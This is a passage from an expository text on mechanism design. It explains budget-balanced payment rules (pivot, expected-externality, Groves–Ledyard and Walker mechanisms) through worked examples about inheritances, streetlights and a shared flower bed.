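Balance is also possible if everybody already knows one person's values. If the whole family knows that the piano is worth 1 to Carla, the organiser needs no report from her. Ana and Ben make their pivot payments to Carla. Ana pays her 6, and neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to lie. An ordinary auction works this way, with the seller in Carla's place. For the same reason, Green and Laffont suggest treating the government as an additional participant whose only interest is the money it receives or pays.

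If Carla's value isn't known, the organiser can ignore it and give her the money anyway, but the piano will then go to the wrong heir whenever Carla values it most. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, asked whether a rule could balance while treating everybody alike. For a public good with a variable amount, and under some technical conditions, the only such rules they found choose an amount by its rank among people's favourite amounts, such as the smallest or the median, and ignore how strongly people feel.

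Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, proved a related result for decisions among any list of options, when values can lie anywhere between two fixed limits. Any deterministic rule that treats all the options alike, makes honest reporting a dominant strategy and always balances the budget must ignore at least one person's values.

Some queues also allow exact balance. Suppose a piano tuner needs one hour at each home, and each hour of waiting costs Ana 9, Ben 6 and Carla 1. The efficient order is Ana, Ben, Carla. In every pair, the person with the lower cost waits an hour for the other, so the total waiting cost is the sum over pairs of the lower cost, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. Each pair leaves out the third person, so S splits. Ana's pivot payment is 7, because she delays both others. Ben's is 1 and Carla's is 0. Each then gets back the lower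 of the other two people's hourly costs, which is 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 6 for Carla. Ana therefore pays 6, Ben pays nothing and Carla receives 6. With two customers, the only pair leaves nobody out, and balance is impossible.

Everyone ranks the positions in a queue in the same order. Mitra and Sen consider the allocation of different objects more generally in *Efficient allocation of heterogeneous commodities with balanced transfers*. In a simple case, three flatmates choose among three rooms, and each values a room at a personal rate per square metre. For rates of 0 or 1, the cross-difference is the size of the largest room, minus twice the middle one, plus the smallest. Rooms of 30, 20 and 10 square metres give 30 − 40 + 10 = 0, and balance is possible for any rates. Rooms of 30, 15 and 10 square metres give 10, and balance is impossible. Balance is also impossible for the piano, which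 is like one room of size 1 and two of size 0 and so gives 1.

### People who have not thought of everything

These results assume that everyone knows which considerations are relevant, even if they don't know one another's values. Pram and Schipper (2025) drop this assumption in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*. For example, a contractor may know that digging near a railway station sometimes turns up an unexploded wartime bomb, while the client has never thought of it and so cannot ask about it.

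In one of their examples, an object is worth 2 to one bidder. A second bidder values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew about a feature that the first bidder has noticed. In a Vickrey auction, the first bidder keeps quiet, wins and pays 1. He gains 1 from his silence, but the object should have gone to the second bidder.

To remedy this, Pram and Schipper have a mediator collect reports, tell everybody which considerations have come up, and ask for more detailed reports until nobody has anything to add. People then make Groves payments based on the final reports. If one person was the first to raise everything that the group ended up considering, the others also split the cost of rewarding that person. In the example, the first bidder receives 1 for speaking up, which makes up for losing the object.

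Rewards don't affect the balance because the participants pay them to one another. Exact balance is possible if and only if, for every set of considerations the group might end up with, S splits into parts that each leave out one person. Pram and Schipper trace the original condition to Holmstrom's 1977 dissertation. A version with pivot payments never runs a deficit, so unforeseen events need not cause one. However, someone who agreed to take part may regret it after having to help pay for a reward she could not have foreseen.

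### How much money is left over in a large group

Even if exact balance is impossible, the surplus may be small. Green and colleagues calculated its average size for a yes-or-no project that costs nothing, when people's values are drawn independently from the same single-peaked distribution, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. As the number of people N grows, expected total pivot payments approach σ√N/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2σ√N.

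The total therefore grows more slowly than the group, and the amount per person shrinks towards zero. If σ is 100 euros, a group of 100 people can expect to pay about 200 euros, or 2 euros each, and a group of 10,000 about 2,000 euros, or 20 cents each. The amount per person shrinks because, in a large group, one person's value rarely outweighs the sum of everybody else's.

If the average value is not zero, expected total payments eventually fall towards zero as the group grows. But a large group then hardly needs the scheme, because the right decision is almost certain in advance. Green and colleagues therefore treat an average of zero as the important case.

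Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock recommended the pivot payment in 1976 as a practical way to make public decisions, and thought that a large electorate could safely ignore the surplus. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard replied in 1977 that an outcome that wastes money is inefficient. They preferred their own tax rule, which balances the budget exactly but does not give participants dominant strategies.

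The surplus is tiny compared with a voter's income, which supports Tideman and Tullock, but the benefit of asking people what they value is also small per head. When values are centred on zero, always building the project or never building it gains nothing on average, while making the right decision every time gains about 0.4σ√N. If the money leaves the group, the payments use up about half of that gain, whether the group has 100 members or 10,000.

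Returning the surplus in equal shares would avoid the waste, but honesty would no longer be a dominant strategy. Suppose a streetlight is worth 1 to Ana, −4 to Ben and 2 to Carla. The total is −1, so the light is not built. Ben is pivotal and pays 3, and each person gets 1 back. If Ana claims 1.50 instead, the light is still not built, but Ben pays 3.50 and Ana's share rises to about 1.17.

Ana takes a risk by doing this. If Carla's value were 2.70, Ana's false claim would change the decision in favour of the light. She would then pay 1.30 for a light worth 1 to her, and even after the refunds she would be about 0.27 worse off than if she had been honest.

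Green and colleagues showed that this risk increasingly outweighs the temptation as the group grows. Two opposing effects distort the best report. People get back part of their own payment, which by itself would lead someone to exaggerate by half in a group of three, but by only 1 per cent in a group of 101. They can also increase their refund by raising other people's payments, which on average moves the best report towards zero. Both effects fade in large groups, so the best report approaches the truth and the probability of a correct decision approaches one.

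This result requires people to have beliefs about one another. In the calculation, everyone expects the others' values to be independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero.

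## 1975 to 2026: Balancing with expected-externality payments

A Groves payment makes honesty a person's best choice whatever the others report. In papers of 1979, the economists Kenneth Arrow, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be best on average for a person who expects the others to be honest too. This weaker requirement let them combine efficient decisions with payments that always sum to zero. Csóka (2021) points out in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* that their result also assumes people's values are independent, so Ana's value tells her nothing about Ben's.

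### Charging for the average effect

Let G_i(r_i) be the total value that the others can expect from the decision when person i reports r_i, averaged over all the values they might have. Person i pays

t_i = −G_i(r_i) + the average of G_j(r_j) over everyone except i.

Each person receives the value their report is expected to bring the others, and pays an equal share of each other person's reward. This is the expected-externality payment, often called AGV or dAGVA after its inventors.

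The payments sum to zero because each G_i is subtracted once, in i's own payment, and added with weight 1/(n − 1) to the payment of each of the other n − 1 people. This holds whether or not the reports are true.

To see why honesty is an equilibrium, suppose the others report honestly. Person i cannot affect the second term of the payment, so i's expected payoff is

the average of [v_i(k*) + the others' values from k*] − an amount i cannot affect.

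For each list of values the others might have, i's true report leads the organiser to the decision that maximises the bracket. A lie cannot do better in any single case, so it cannot do better on average. The reasoning is the same as for Groves payments, except that the others' average value replaces the value they report.

In the piano auction, suppose each heir's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If Ana reports r, the other two get the piano only when the higher of their values is above r. Averaging over their possible values gives

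G(r) = (1000 − r³)/150.

For reports of 9, 6 and 1, this amount is 1.81 for Ana, 5.23 for Ben and 6.66 for Carla. Ana pays the average of the other two amounts minus her own, which is about 4.14. By the same rule, Ben receives about 0.99 and Carla about 3.14. The exact payments are 1241/300, −298/300 and −943/300, which sum to zero. *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (Csóka and Viczián, 2026) derives the same formula for three people deciding who gets a calf.

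These are also the payments from the bidding game that Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer designed for equal partners, in which an heir with value v bids v³/150. In that game the heirs need to know the distribution of values to choose their bids, while here the organiser needs to know it to write the rule.

### From balance on average to balance in every case

The amount v³/150 is also what an heir with value v expects to pay in Vickrey's auction. Ana, with a value of 9, would pay 6 against Ben and Carla's actual bids, but before the bidding she expects to pay 4.86. The expected-externality rule charges her 4.86 for certain. It also charges Ben 1.44 and Carla 0.01, and gives Ana half of each charge, so she pays about 4.14 net.

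The same conversion works for any payments that balance on average, provided values are independent. The first step replaces each person's payment with its average given that person's own report. This doesn't change anyone's incentives, because every report, true or false, still costs the same on average. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) proves this for markets with many buyers and sellers.

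After this step person i owes c_i(r_i), which may be more or less than its mean. The second step divides the difference equally among the others:

t_i = c_i(r_i) − the average, over everyone except i, of [c_j(r_j) − the mean of c_j].

The extra term averages zero and does not depend on i's report, so i's incentives are unchanged. Adding up the payments leaves only the sum of the means, which is zero because the original payments balanced on average.

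The original payments could be those of the bank that paid each heir 5/3 in advance and then collected the winner's Vickrey payment. The two steps turn them into payments of 4.14, −0.99 and −3.14, which need no bank. Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, gave a simple proof of the equivalence for people who know only their own value when they decide whether to take part. They interpret it as a result about the efficient allocation of risk. The bank gained on some sets of bids and lost on others. People with quasi-linear utility do not mind such risks, so the heirs can carry them instead.

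Researchers now use this equivalence to find the best decision rule under the easier condition, that payments balance on average, and then convert the payments so that they balance every time. *Optimally Curating an Event* (2026) does this and finds that an organiser who must balance payments every time does as well as one who must balance them only on average. According to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), economists had shown by 1995 that exact balance is possible for every decision rule compatible with honesty in a Bayesian equilibrium, though people may then prefer not to take part.

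The conversion weakens other guarantees. Honesty was a dominant strategy for Ana in Vickrey's auction, but under the converted payments it is best only on average. The payments can also charge people who get nothing. If the heirs' values are 9, 8 and 1, Ben pays 0.98 without getting the piano. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) therefore notes that the method requires freedom to charge or pay anyone, and that someone who expected to gain may end up losing.

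Babaioff and colleagues avoid both problems in a narrower case, where one buyer and one seller face a randomized rule and payments are averaged over the rule's own random draws. If trade happens half the time and the buyer should pay 2 on average, he can pay the seller 4 when they trade and nothing otherwise. The payments then balance after every draw, and neither trader regrets taking part. Odahara's *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) also preserves dominant strategies, by leaving people unsure which of several balanced payment rules will apply.

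### When the others lie or the distribution is wrong

Expected-externality payments balance off equilibrium, but honesty may stop being the best choice there. The part of Ana's payment that depends on her report, r, is r³/150, and she owes it whether or not she wins. If she learns that Ben and Carla will both claim 10, she cannot outbid them and does best to report 0, which saves her 4.86. If she learns that both will claim 0, she can win the piano for almost nothing by claiming slightly more. In either case, she would gain nothing by changing her report in Vickrey's auction.

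A mistake about the distribution has a similar effect. Suppose the organiser uses the range from 0 to 10, but the heirs' values all lie between 0 and 5. If the others are honest, an heir who claims r (up to 5) wins with probability r²/25 and pays r³/150. An heir with a value of 1 does best by claiming 4.

All three heirs have this reason to exaggerate. If they know the true range, there is an equilibrium in which each multiplies their value by about 1.59, so the piano still goes to the heir who values it most. But if only Ben's values stop at 5, Ana and Carla face weaker competition than Ben does and exaggerate more, so the piano sometimes goes to the wrong heir.

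Even with the right distribution of values, two people can profit by lying together. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to a free streetlight, worth either 10 or −6 to each of three neighbours with equal chances. Any two neighbours can expect a total value of 7 if the third reports 10, and 5 if the third reports −6.

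Suppose the light is worth −6 to Ana, 10 to Ben and −6 to Carla. If all three are honest, it does not go up, and Ana and Carla each pay Ben 1. If Ana claims 10 instead, it goes up and Carla pays 1 to each of the other two. Ana and Ben's combined payoff rises from 1 to 6, so Ben can compensate Ana, while Carla's payoff falls to −8. Ana and Ben needn't know Carla's value to agree to this, because the same lie also raises their total, from 3 to 4, if the light is worth 10 to her.

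Honest play can also break down without collusion. In another of Csóka's examples, an organiser chooses between no investment, a small one and a big one for three people. The small investment costs Carla 10, is worth 10 or 20 to Ana, and is worth nothing to Ben. The big one costs Carla 30, is worth 20 or 32 to Ana, and is worth 5 or 10 to Ben. Ana's and Ben's values are each equally likely to be low or high. The organiser invests nothing if Ana reports low, makes the small investment if only she reports high, and makes the big one if both do. Each decision is efficient if the reports are honest. Under the expected-externality payments, Ana pays 15 for reporting high, and Ben pays 4 for doing so.

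When Ana's value is high, she always gains by reporting high, since she gets at least 20 at a cost of 15. Ben can therefore expect her to report high at least half the time, so when his value is high, reporting high is worth at least 5 to him on average. It costs him only 4, so he reports high. Ana can now expect Ben to report high at least half the time. When her value is low, reporting high then gets her at least 15 on average at a cost of 15, so she can't lose on average and gains if Ben ever exaggerates. Once she always reports high, Ben gains by reporting high even when his value is low. They end up with the big investment every time, which loses 5 in total when both values are low.

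Honesty is still a Bayesian equilibrium in this example, but a fragile one, because Ana neither gains nor loses by lying when her value is low and Ben is honest. Csóka proves that this kind of reasoning never rules out honesty when each list of values has only one efficient decision. This guarantee is weak, because a tiny change in the values would satisfy that condition but give Ana only a tiny incentive to be honest.

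This problem doesn't arise with two people, because Ana's report then affects only Ben, and Ben pays for the effect. With three, Ben and Carla each pay half of the reward for Ana's report, even if one gains from it and the other loses. Csóka and Viczián suggest that economists may have overlooked the weakness partly because it doesn't appear in two-person examples.

Csóka, Liu and colleagues, in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, remove the equal shares. In their Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, the organiser processes the reports in a fixed order. If a report changes other people's expected payoffs, the person who made it receives their gains and compensates them for their losses. In the streetlight example, Ana, Ben and Carla report −6, −6 and 10, and each expects 3 before any reports come in.

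- Ana's −6 lowers what Ben and Carla expect to 2.5 each, so she pays each of them 0.5.
- Ben's −6 means that the light will not go up. This raises Ana's expected payoff from −1.5 to 0, so she pays him 1.5. It lowers Carla's from 2.5 to 0, so he pays her 2.5.
- Carla's 10 changes nothing.

Ana pays 2.5, Ben pays 0.5 and Carla receives 3. An honest neighbour is guaranteed an expected payoff of 3, measured before she learns her own value, whatever the others report. The three guarantees add up to 9, the group's highest possible expected total, so Ana and Ben cannot gain together by lying to an honest Carla. Under expected-externality payments, by contrast, an honest neighbour's expected payoff falls to 1 if the other two both report 10 or both report −6.

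If we average this rule over all possible orders for the piano, Ana pays 4.56, Ben receives 2.46 and Carla receives 2.10. Compared with expected-externality payments, the averaged rule lowers the standard deviation of an heir's final payoff from about 2.2 to about 1.0, based on the variances that Csóka and Viczián calculate. It also raises the standard deviation of the payments from about 2.3 to 3.0, so the heirs need more cash at hand.

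The organiser still has to know the distribution of values. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) drops this requirement but has to give weaker guarantees. When a group repeatedly allocates a single good, its mechanism achieves about 87 per cent of the greatest possible total.

### Values that are related

Neighbours' opinions of a streetlight are seldom independent. If Ana and Ben live on the same dark street, Ana can infer something about Ben's view from her own. The expected-externality payment then no longer works as before, because the organiser calculates G_i from what somebody with the reported value would expect, and someone who misreports their value has different expectations.

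With three or more people, however, related values can make balance easier, because the organiser can check the reports against one another. Suppose any two neighbours hold the same view of the light with probability 0.8, whatever that view is. Ana bets Carla 10 that her own report will match Ben's. Ben likewise bets Ana 10 that his report will match Carla's, and Carla bets Ben 10 that hers will match Ana's. Each bet only moves money between two neighbours, so the payments always sum to zero.

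Ana's report affects her own money only through her own bet. She expects to win 6 if she is honest and lose 6 if she lies. Lying therefore costs her 12 on average, which is more than she could ever gain by changing the decision about the light. She also expects to lose 6 on Ben's bet, so an honest neighbour breaks even on average. Honesty is now best under any decision rule, even one that puts up the light only when everybody dislikes it.

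D'Aspremont, Jacques Crémer and Gérard-Varet worked out when such bets exist. Their Condition B requires a set of balanced payments that, leaving the decision aside, makes honesty strictly best. The organiser can then multiply the payments until they outweigh whatever people could gain by influencing the decision. D'Aspremont and Crémer (2024) recount in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes* that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for every decision rule to be possible. It never holds for two people, because Ben would have to take the other side of Ana's bet and could win it by lying.

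For three or more people, the condition is typical in the sense that it holds for an open and dense set of distributions, but not under some other definitions. The bets it requires may be absurdly large, however. If neighbours agree with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, each would have to bet more than 250 over a light worth at most 10. If the true probability is 0.49, the same bets make lying profitable. The bets also create a bad equilibrium in which everybody claims 10 because they expect the others to and don't want to lose the bet by disagreeing, so the light goes up even if all three hate it.

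Most real cases lie between independent and fully revealing values. A neighbour's value may depend on how dark the street is, which the others also see, and on where her bedroom is, which tells her nothing about them. D'Aspremont and Crémer group values that go with the same beliefs about others. Their organiser uses bets to make people honest about which group their value is in, and expected-externality payments to make them honest within it. They show that this is possible exactly when the groups satisfy Condition B, which is also when any surplus or deficit left by Groves payments can be shared out without giving anyone a reason to lie.

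These results assume that people have to take part. When participation is voluntary, efficiency and budget balance often can't both be achieved if people's values are independent, but they can sometimes be achieved if values are related. Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an outside organiser can offer each person a bet on which honest people break even on average and liars lose. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, asked what happens if no outsider takes the other side of the bet. A participant who would collect when Ana appears to lie has a reason to misreport so that Ana's honest report looks false.

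They found that the group can do without the outsider if the distribution also satisfies a condition called Identifiability. It requires that whenever the pattern of reports differs from what honesty would produce, some person can send a report which proves that this person is not the only one lying. The organiser can safely pay such a person. With both conditions, the group can carry out any decision rule whose expected total value is not negative, while balancing the budget exactly and leaving nobody expecting to lose by taking part. It can also divide the expected gains however it likes. Identifiability typically holds for three or more people when nobody has more possible values than there are combinations of the others' values.

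### Decisions that follow one another

People often learn their values over time, and early decisions reveal what others reported. Suppose Ben can sell Ana a load of firewood in spring and another in autumn. Each load costs him 2 or 8, with equal chances. The cost is the same both times, and only he knows it. Everyone knows that the spring load is worth 6 to Ana. The autumn load is worth 5 or 10 to her, with equal chances, and she learns which in summer. A spring delivery is efficient only if the cost is 2, and an autumn delivery is efficient unless the cost is 8 and the wood is worth 5.

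Under the simple expected-externality payment for her autumn report, Ana pays 4 more for claiming 10 than for claiming 5. The higher claim brings an extra delivery only if Ben's cost is 8, which has a probability of one half, so it raises his expected cost by 4. If Ana didn't know his cost, this payment would deter a false claim of 10, because the claim would bring her wood worth 5 only half the time, an expected gain of 2.5.

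But Ana can infer Ben's cost from whether he delivered wood in spring. If he didn't, she knows that his cost is 8 and that claiming a value of 10 will get her a load. She then pays 4 for wood worth 5 to her, and Ben spends 8 to supply it.

The organiser could instead charge Ana 8 for claiming 10 whenever Ben has reported a cost of 8. This would keep Ana honest, but Ben would receive the money and might report a high cost to collect it. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) solves this problem by basing payments only on the change that a new report makes to what the others could already expect. If Ben has reported 8, Ana pays him 4 for claiming 10 and receives 4 from him for claiming 5. Claiming 10 still leaves her 8 worse off in payments than claiming 5, so she stays honest. Ben expects the payment to average zero, so it gives him no reason to misstate his cost in spring.

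The payment for Ben's report is calculated the same way. Ana can expect a total value of 13.5 from the two loads if he reports a cost of 2, and 5 if he reports 8. The average is 9.25, so she pays him 4.25 in the first case and he pays her 4.25 in the second. All the money passes between the two of them, so the budget balances in each season. Athey and Segal's Balanced Team Mechanism extends the method to any number of people and to a sequence of decisions that may never end.

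As in the one-off case, its guarantees are weaker with three or more people. Csóka cites an example in which every situation has a single efficient plan, yet ruling out unwise strategies step by step still eliminates all efficient behaviour. Having a single efficient plan therefore no longer protects honesty, as it did in a one-off decision. The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism also extends to repeated decisions, by counting each report's effect on the others' future payoffs. Csóka and colleagues show that each person's expected payoff is the same in all its Nash equilibria, even when people take hidden actions or can observe others' earlier values. For Ana and Ben's firewood, the two mechanisms prescribe the same payments, because there are only two traders and only one of them learns something new at a time.

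## 1977 to 1981: Tax rules that balance for every message

### Why Groves and Ledyard gave up dominant strategies

Expected-externality payments balance the budget, but the organiser has to know how people's values are distributed. The tax rule that Groves and Ledyard preferred to the pivot payment balances the budget without this knowledge. In *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, Groves and Ledyard (1977) objected that ordinary Groves payments require people to report a whole curve, giving their value for every possible amount of a public good, and usually leave a surplus or a deficit.

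The second complaint mattered more to them than it had to Groves in 1973, because they were modelling a whole economy instead of a firm. In their model, people buy ordinary goods in markets, the government buys public goods with tax revenue, and people spend everything they have left after tax. If taxes came to more than the public goods cost, people could not afford everything the firms had produced, and some of it would go unsold. So the economy can be in equilibrium only if taxes exactly cover the cost of the public goods.

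A balanced rule with dominant strategies cannot always be efficient, so Groves and Ledyard kept balance and efficiency but let each person's best message depend on the others' messages. They required only that the messages form a Nash equilibrium.

Dominance was also harder to defend in their model, which drops the assumption of quasi-linear utility. Ana's tax depends on what the others report, and a higher tax leaves her poorer, which may change what a public good is worth to her. Her best report can then depend on the others' reports even under an ordinary Groves payment. Groves and Ledyard compare their assumption that each taxpayer takes the others' messages as given to the usual assumption that shoppers take prices as given.

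### The quadratic tax

Ana, Ben and Carla want to plant a flower bed in their courtyard, at 3 euros a square metre. A bed of y square metres is worth 12y − y²/2 euros to Ana, 9y − y²/2 to Ben and 6y − y²/2 to Carla. One more square metre is worth about 12 − y euros to Ana, 9 − y to Ben and 6 − y to Carla. Carla doesn't want the bed to be larger than 6 square metres because she would rather keep some paving. At the efficient size, the three values of one more square metre add up to its price of 3 euros, so 27 − 3y = 3 and the bed should be 8 square metres.

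Suppose each neighbour names an amount, possibly negative, to add to the bed, and the size is the sum of the three messages. If they split the bill equally, each pays 1 euro per square metre. Ana then wants 11 square metres, Ben 8 and Carla 5. Ana keeps adding and Carla keeps subtracting, so there is no equilibrium.

Groves and Ledyard add a charge for standing apart from the others. Write m_i for person i's message, y for the sum of all the messages, c for the cost per unit and n for the number of people. Person i pays

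t_i = α_i·c·y + (γ/2)·[((n − 1)/n)·(m_i − μ_i)² − s_i²].

The first term is a share α_i of the cost, and the shares add up to 1. In the bracket, μ_i is the average of the others' messages and s_i² is their sample variance, which measures how much the others disagree. The organiser fixes the positive number γ in advance. Ana needs only the average and variance of the others' messages to work out her tax.

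With equal shares and γ = 1, the flower bed example has one equilibrium. Ana sends 17/3, Ben 8/3 and Carla −1/3, which add up to 8. Ana's message is 4.5 above the average of the other two, so a further square metre would add 4 euros to her tax, 1 for her share of the cost and 3 for moving further from the others. It would also be worth 4 euros to her. Ben's message equals the average of the other two, so a further square metre would add 1 euro to his tax, which is what it is worth to him. Carla's message is 4.5 below the average of the other two, so asking for a further square metre would bring her closer to them and cut her tax by 2 euros, but the extra flowers would bother her by the same amount.

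These additions to the tax, 4, 1 and −2, sum to the price of a square metre. They would do so whatever messages people sent, because the distances m_i − μ_i sum to zero across the group. When each person's addition also equals their own value, the values sum to the price too, so the bed has the efficient size. Groves and Ledyard prove that every equilibrium is efficient under fairly general conditions, and that any efficient allocation can arise as an equilibrium if the government first redistributes wealth.

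Ana pays 12.50 euros, Ben receives 1 and Carla pays 12.50. Their net payments total 24 euros, the cost of 8 square metres. After tax, Ana gains 51.50 euros from the bed, Ben gains 41 and Carla gains 3.50.

### Why the taxes always cover the cost

Rearranging the bracket in the tax rule shows that it is a set of side payments. For each pair of people who send different messages, each of the two pays a fine of γ/(2n) times the squared gap between their messages, and the other n − 2 people share the money equally. In the flower-bed example, Ana and Ben each pay a sixth of the squared gap between their messages, and Carla receives a third of it.

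At the equilibrium, Ana's message is 3 above Ben's and 6 above Carla's. She pays fines of 9/6 and 36/6 euros, 7.50 in total, and gets 3 back for the gap between Ben's and Carla's messages. With her 8 euro share of the cost, she pays 12.50 overall. Ben's message is between the other two. He pays 3 in fines and collects 12 because Ana's and Carla's messages are so far apart, and the net 9 euros more than covers his 8 euro share.

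Every fine goes to other neighbours, so the fines cancel when the taxes are added up, and the remaining cost shares add up to the cost whatever the messages are. Suppose Ana asks for 10 square metres and the other two ask for nothing. Her tax is 10 + 100/6 + 100/6, or about 43.33, and Ben and Carla each receive about 6.67. The taxes add up to 30, the cost of 10 square metres, although these messages are far from an equilibrium.

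The rule needs at least three people. With only two, a gap between their messages would produce a fine, but there would be no third person to receive it.

### Groves payments for quadratic reports

The tax is also a Groves payment, of a restricted kind. The organiser can read the message m_i as a report that y units are worth

(γ·m_i + α_i·c)·y − (γ/(2n))·y²

to person i. The amount with the highest reported value net of cost is then exactly the sum of the messages, and the tax has the Groves form for these reports. The total reported value is quadratic, which is the exception that let the courtyard's gardening payments balance for three or more people.

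Ana's message of 17/3 amounts to reporting that a bed of y square metres is worth (20/3)y − y²/6 euros to her. At 8 square metres, this curve and her true one both rise by 4 euros per square metre, but elsewhere they differ. Her first square metre is really worth about 12 euros, while the reported curve starts out rising by 6.67 euros per square metre. Groves and Ledyard point out that their rule doesn't allow a person to send the true curve, so the person has to approximate it.

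The approximation has to be accurate at the final size of the bed, so it depends on what the others do. If Ben and Carla's requests totaled 0 instead of 7/3, Ana's best message would rise from about 5.67 to 6.60. Under an ordinary Groves payment, reporting her true curve would be best whatever Ben and Carla did. Novikov describes a later rule of the same type for dividing a resource, which also gives up dominant strategies to balance the budget.

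All three neighbours' true values happen to be quadratic with the same curvature, so an organiser who knew this could have balanced the budget and kept dominant strategies too. The Groves–Ledyard rule works without such knowledge, for values of many other shapes.

### The odd one out

Now suppose Ben likes flowers as much as Ana does, and Carla wants no more than 3 square metres. One more square metre is worth 12 − y to Ana and to Ben, and 3 − y to Carla. The efficient size is still 8. Ana and Ben each send 17/3 and Carla sends −10/3.

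Ana and Ben agree, so Carla collects no fine from them. She pays 13.50 euros for her distance from each of them plus her 8 euro share, a total of 35 euros. Ana and Ben receive 5.50 euros each. A bed of this size is worth −8 euros to Carla, so she ends up 43 euros worse off than if nobody had planted anything.

The organiser can reduce Carla's fine by raising γ, which leads people to send messages closer together. With γ = 10, Carla pays 2.70 euros in fines instead of 27, but she would still lose 18.70, most of it from her share of the bill and the bed itself. A larger γ also makes mistakes more expensive. If Ana asked for 10 square metres and the others for none, her tax would now be about 343 euros instead of 43.

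Quasi-linear utility lets Carla's money go below zero, but in practice she might not be able to pay. If she has only 10 euros and Ana and Ben each send 17/3, her cheapest message costs 16.25. Groves and Ledyard (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, give a more extreme case. Everyone except one person wants to spend all their wealth on the public good, and that person has no interest in it. The fines on this person help pay for still more of the public good, until the group's plans cost more than its total wealth. This person then owes more than they own, whatever message they send.

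To rule this out, Groves and Ledyard assume that every efficient allocation leaves at least a little wealth for ordinary goods. If cost shares are also proportional to wealth (above a minimum), an equilibrium exists. The larger γ is, the less wealth has to be left over. They had hoped to show that their rule has an equilibrium whenever the economy has a Lindahl allocation, but in these cases it does not.

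### Personal prices

In a Lindahl allocation, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, each person has a personal price per unit of the public good. These prices add up to the cost of a unit, and at their own price, everyone wants the same quantity. Van Essen (2009), in *A Simple Supermodular Mechanism that Implements Lindahl Allocations*, compares this with an ordinary market, where everyone faces the same price and buys different quantities.

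For the first flower bed, the Lindahl prices are 4 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −2 for Carla. Ana pays 32 euros, Ben pays 8 and Carla receives 16. All three end up 32 euros better off, though their gains are equal only because their values have the same curvature. Under the Groves–Ledyard rule, these prices apply to the last square metre but not to the earlier ones, so the total bills are different.

A Lindahl allocation cannot leave anyone worse off than having no public good. At her own price, Carla could have chosen no bed and paid nothing, but she prefers 8 square metres with 16 euros. The same is true when she wants no more than 3 square metres. Her price is then −5, so she receives 40 euros for a bed that is worth −8 to her. The Groves–Ledyard rule would have left her 43 worse off.

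The prices are hard to find. If the organiser charges people according to what they say the last unit is worth to them, they have a reason to understate it, as Samuelson warned. Hurwicz showed how to get round this with balanced payments in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979), which had circulated since 1976. Laffont and Maskin describe his result as a refinement of Groves and Ledyard's, since it requires equilibria to be Lindahl allocations as well as efficient. Groves and Ledyard renamed their "Optimal" government the quadratic government once it was clear that other rules also had efficient equilibria.

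Hurwicz's rule for public goods asks each person for both a price and a quantity. Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, needs only one number from each. As in the Groves–Ledyard rule, person i names an amount m_i to add, and y is the sum. The people form a ring, and person i pays

t_i = p_i·y, with p_i = c/n + m_(i+1) − m_(i+2),

where i + 1 and i + 2 are the next two people round the ring. With three people, these are the neighbours on either side. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007), which presents software for running such rules, gives the area of grass in a city as an example of what a group might choose this way.

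Each message appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the personal prices always add up to c and the payments to c·y. The rule needs no charge for disagreement.

Person i's own message does not enter p_i, so Ana faces a fixed price per square metre given what the others send, and she can bring the bed to any size by choosing her message. In a Nash equilibrium, the bed must therefore be the size she likes best at her price. The same is true of Ben and Carla, and there is only one bed, so all three want the same size at their own prices, which makes the outcome a Lindahl allocation. No one is worse off in equilibrium for taking part, because each person could have chosen a message that cancelled the others' and left them with no bed and no bill.

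Every Lindahl allocation is also an equilibrium of the rule. In the flower-bed example, with the ring running from Ana to Ben to Carla, the messages have to satisfy

1 + m_Ben − m_Carla = 4, 1 + m_Carla − m_Ana = 1 and 1 + m_Ana − m_Ben = −2,

and add up to 8. The solution is 5/3 for Ana, 14/3 for Ben and 5/3 for Carla. Ana's large bill comes from the gap between Ben's message and Carla's, not from anything she has said herself.

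In bigger groups, it matters that each person's price uses the messages of the next two people and not those of the neighbors on either side. If four people in a ring used their neighbors' messages, the first person's price would be c/4 + m_2 − m_4 and the third person's would be c/4 + m_4 − m_2. These two prices would always sum to half the cost, so the mechanism could not reach most Lindahl allocations.

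Walker's rule, like the quadratic tax, needs at least three people, because in a group of two the person two places after each member is that same member. Hurwicz's *Balanced outcome functions yielding Walrasian and Lindahl allocations at Nash equilibrium points* (1979) covered groups of two or more.

For indivisible objects, there is another way to make sure that nobody loses by taking part. In *The Relation Between Implementability and the Core*, Miyagawa (2002) considers rules under which a person who ends up with only what they started with neither pays nor receives anything. In one of his examples, an owner sells an object to one of two buyers, who value it at 5 and 3. Suppose the first buyer wins at an equilibrium and pays 6. He would have been better off losing and paying nothing, so no message he could send would have let him lose. He still could not lose if the object were worth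 only 2 to him, so he would win it again, which would be inefficient because the other buyer values it at 3.

A rule of this kind whose equilibria are always efficient therefore cannot overcharge the winner. Miyagawa proves the stronger result that no group of participants could do better by trading among themselves. This result does not help the heirs with their piano, because a balanced rule has to pay the other heirs if the winner pays anything.

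### Balanced books and impossible outcomes

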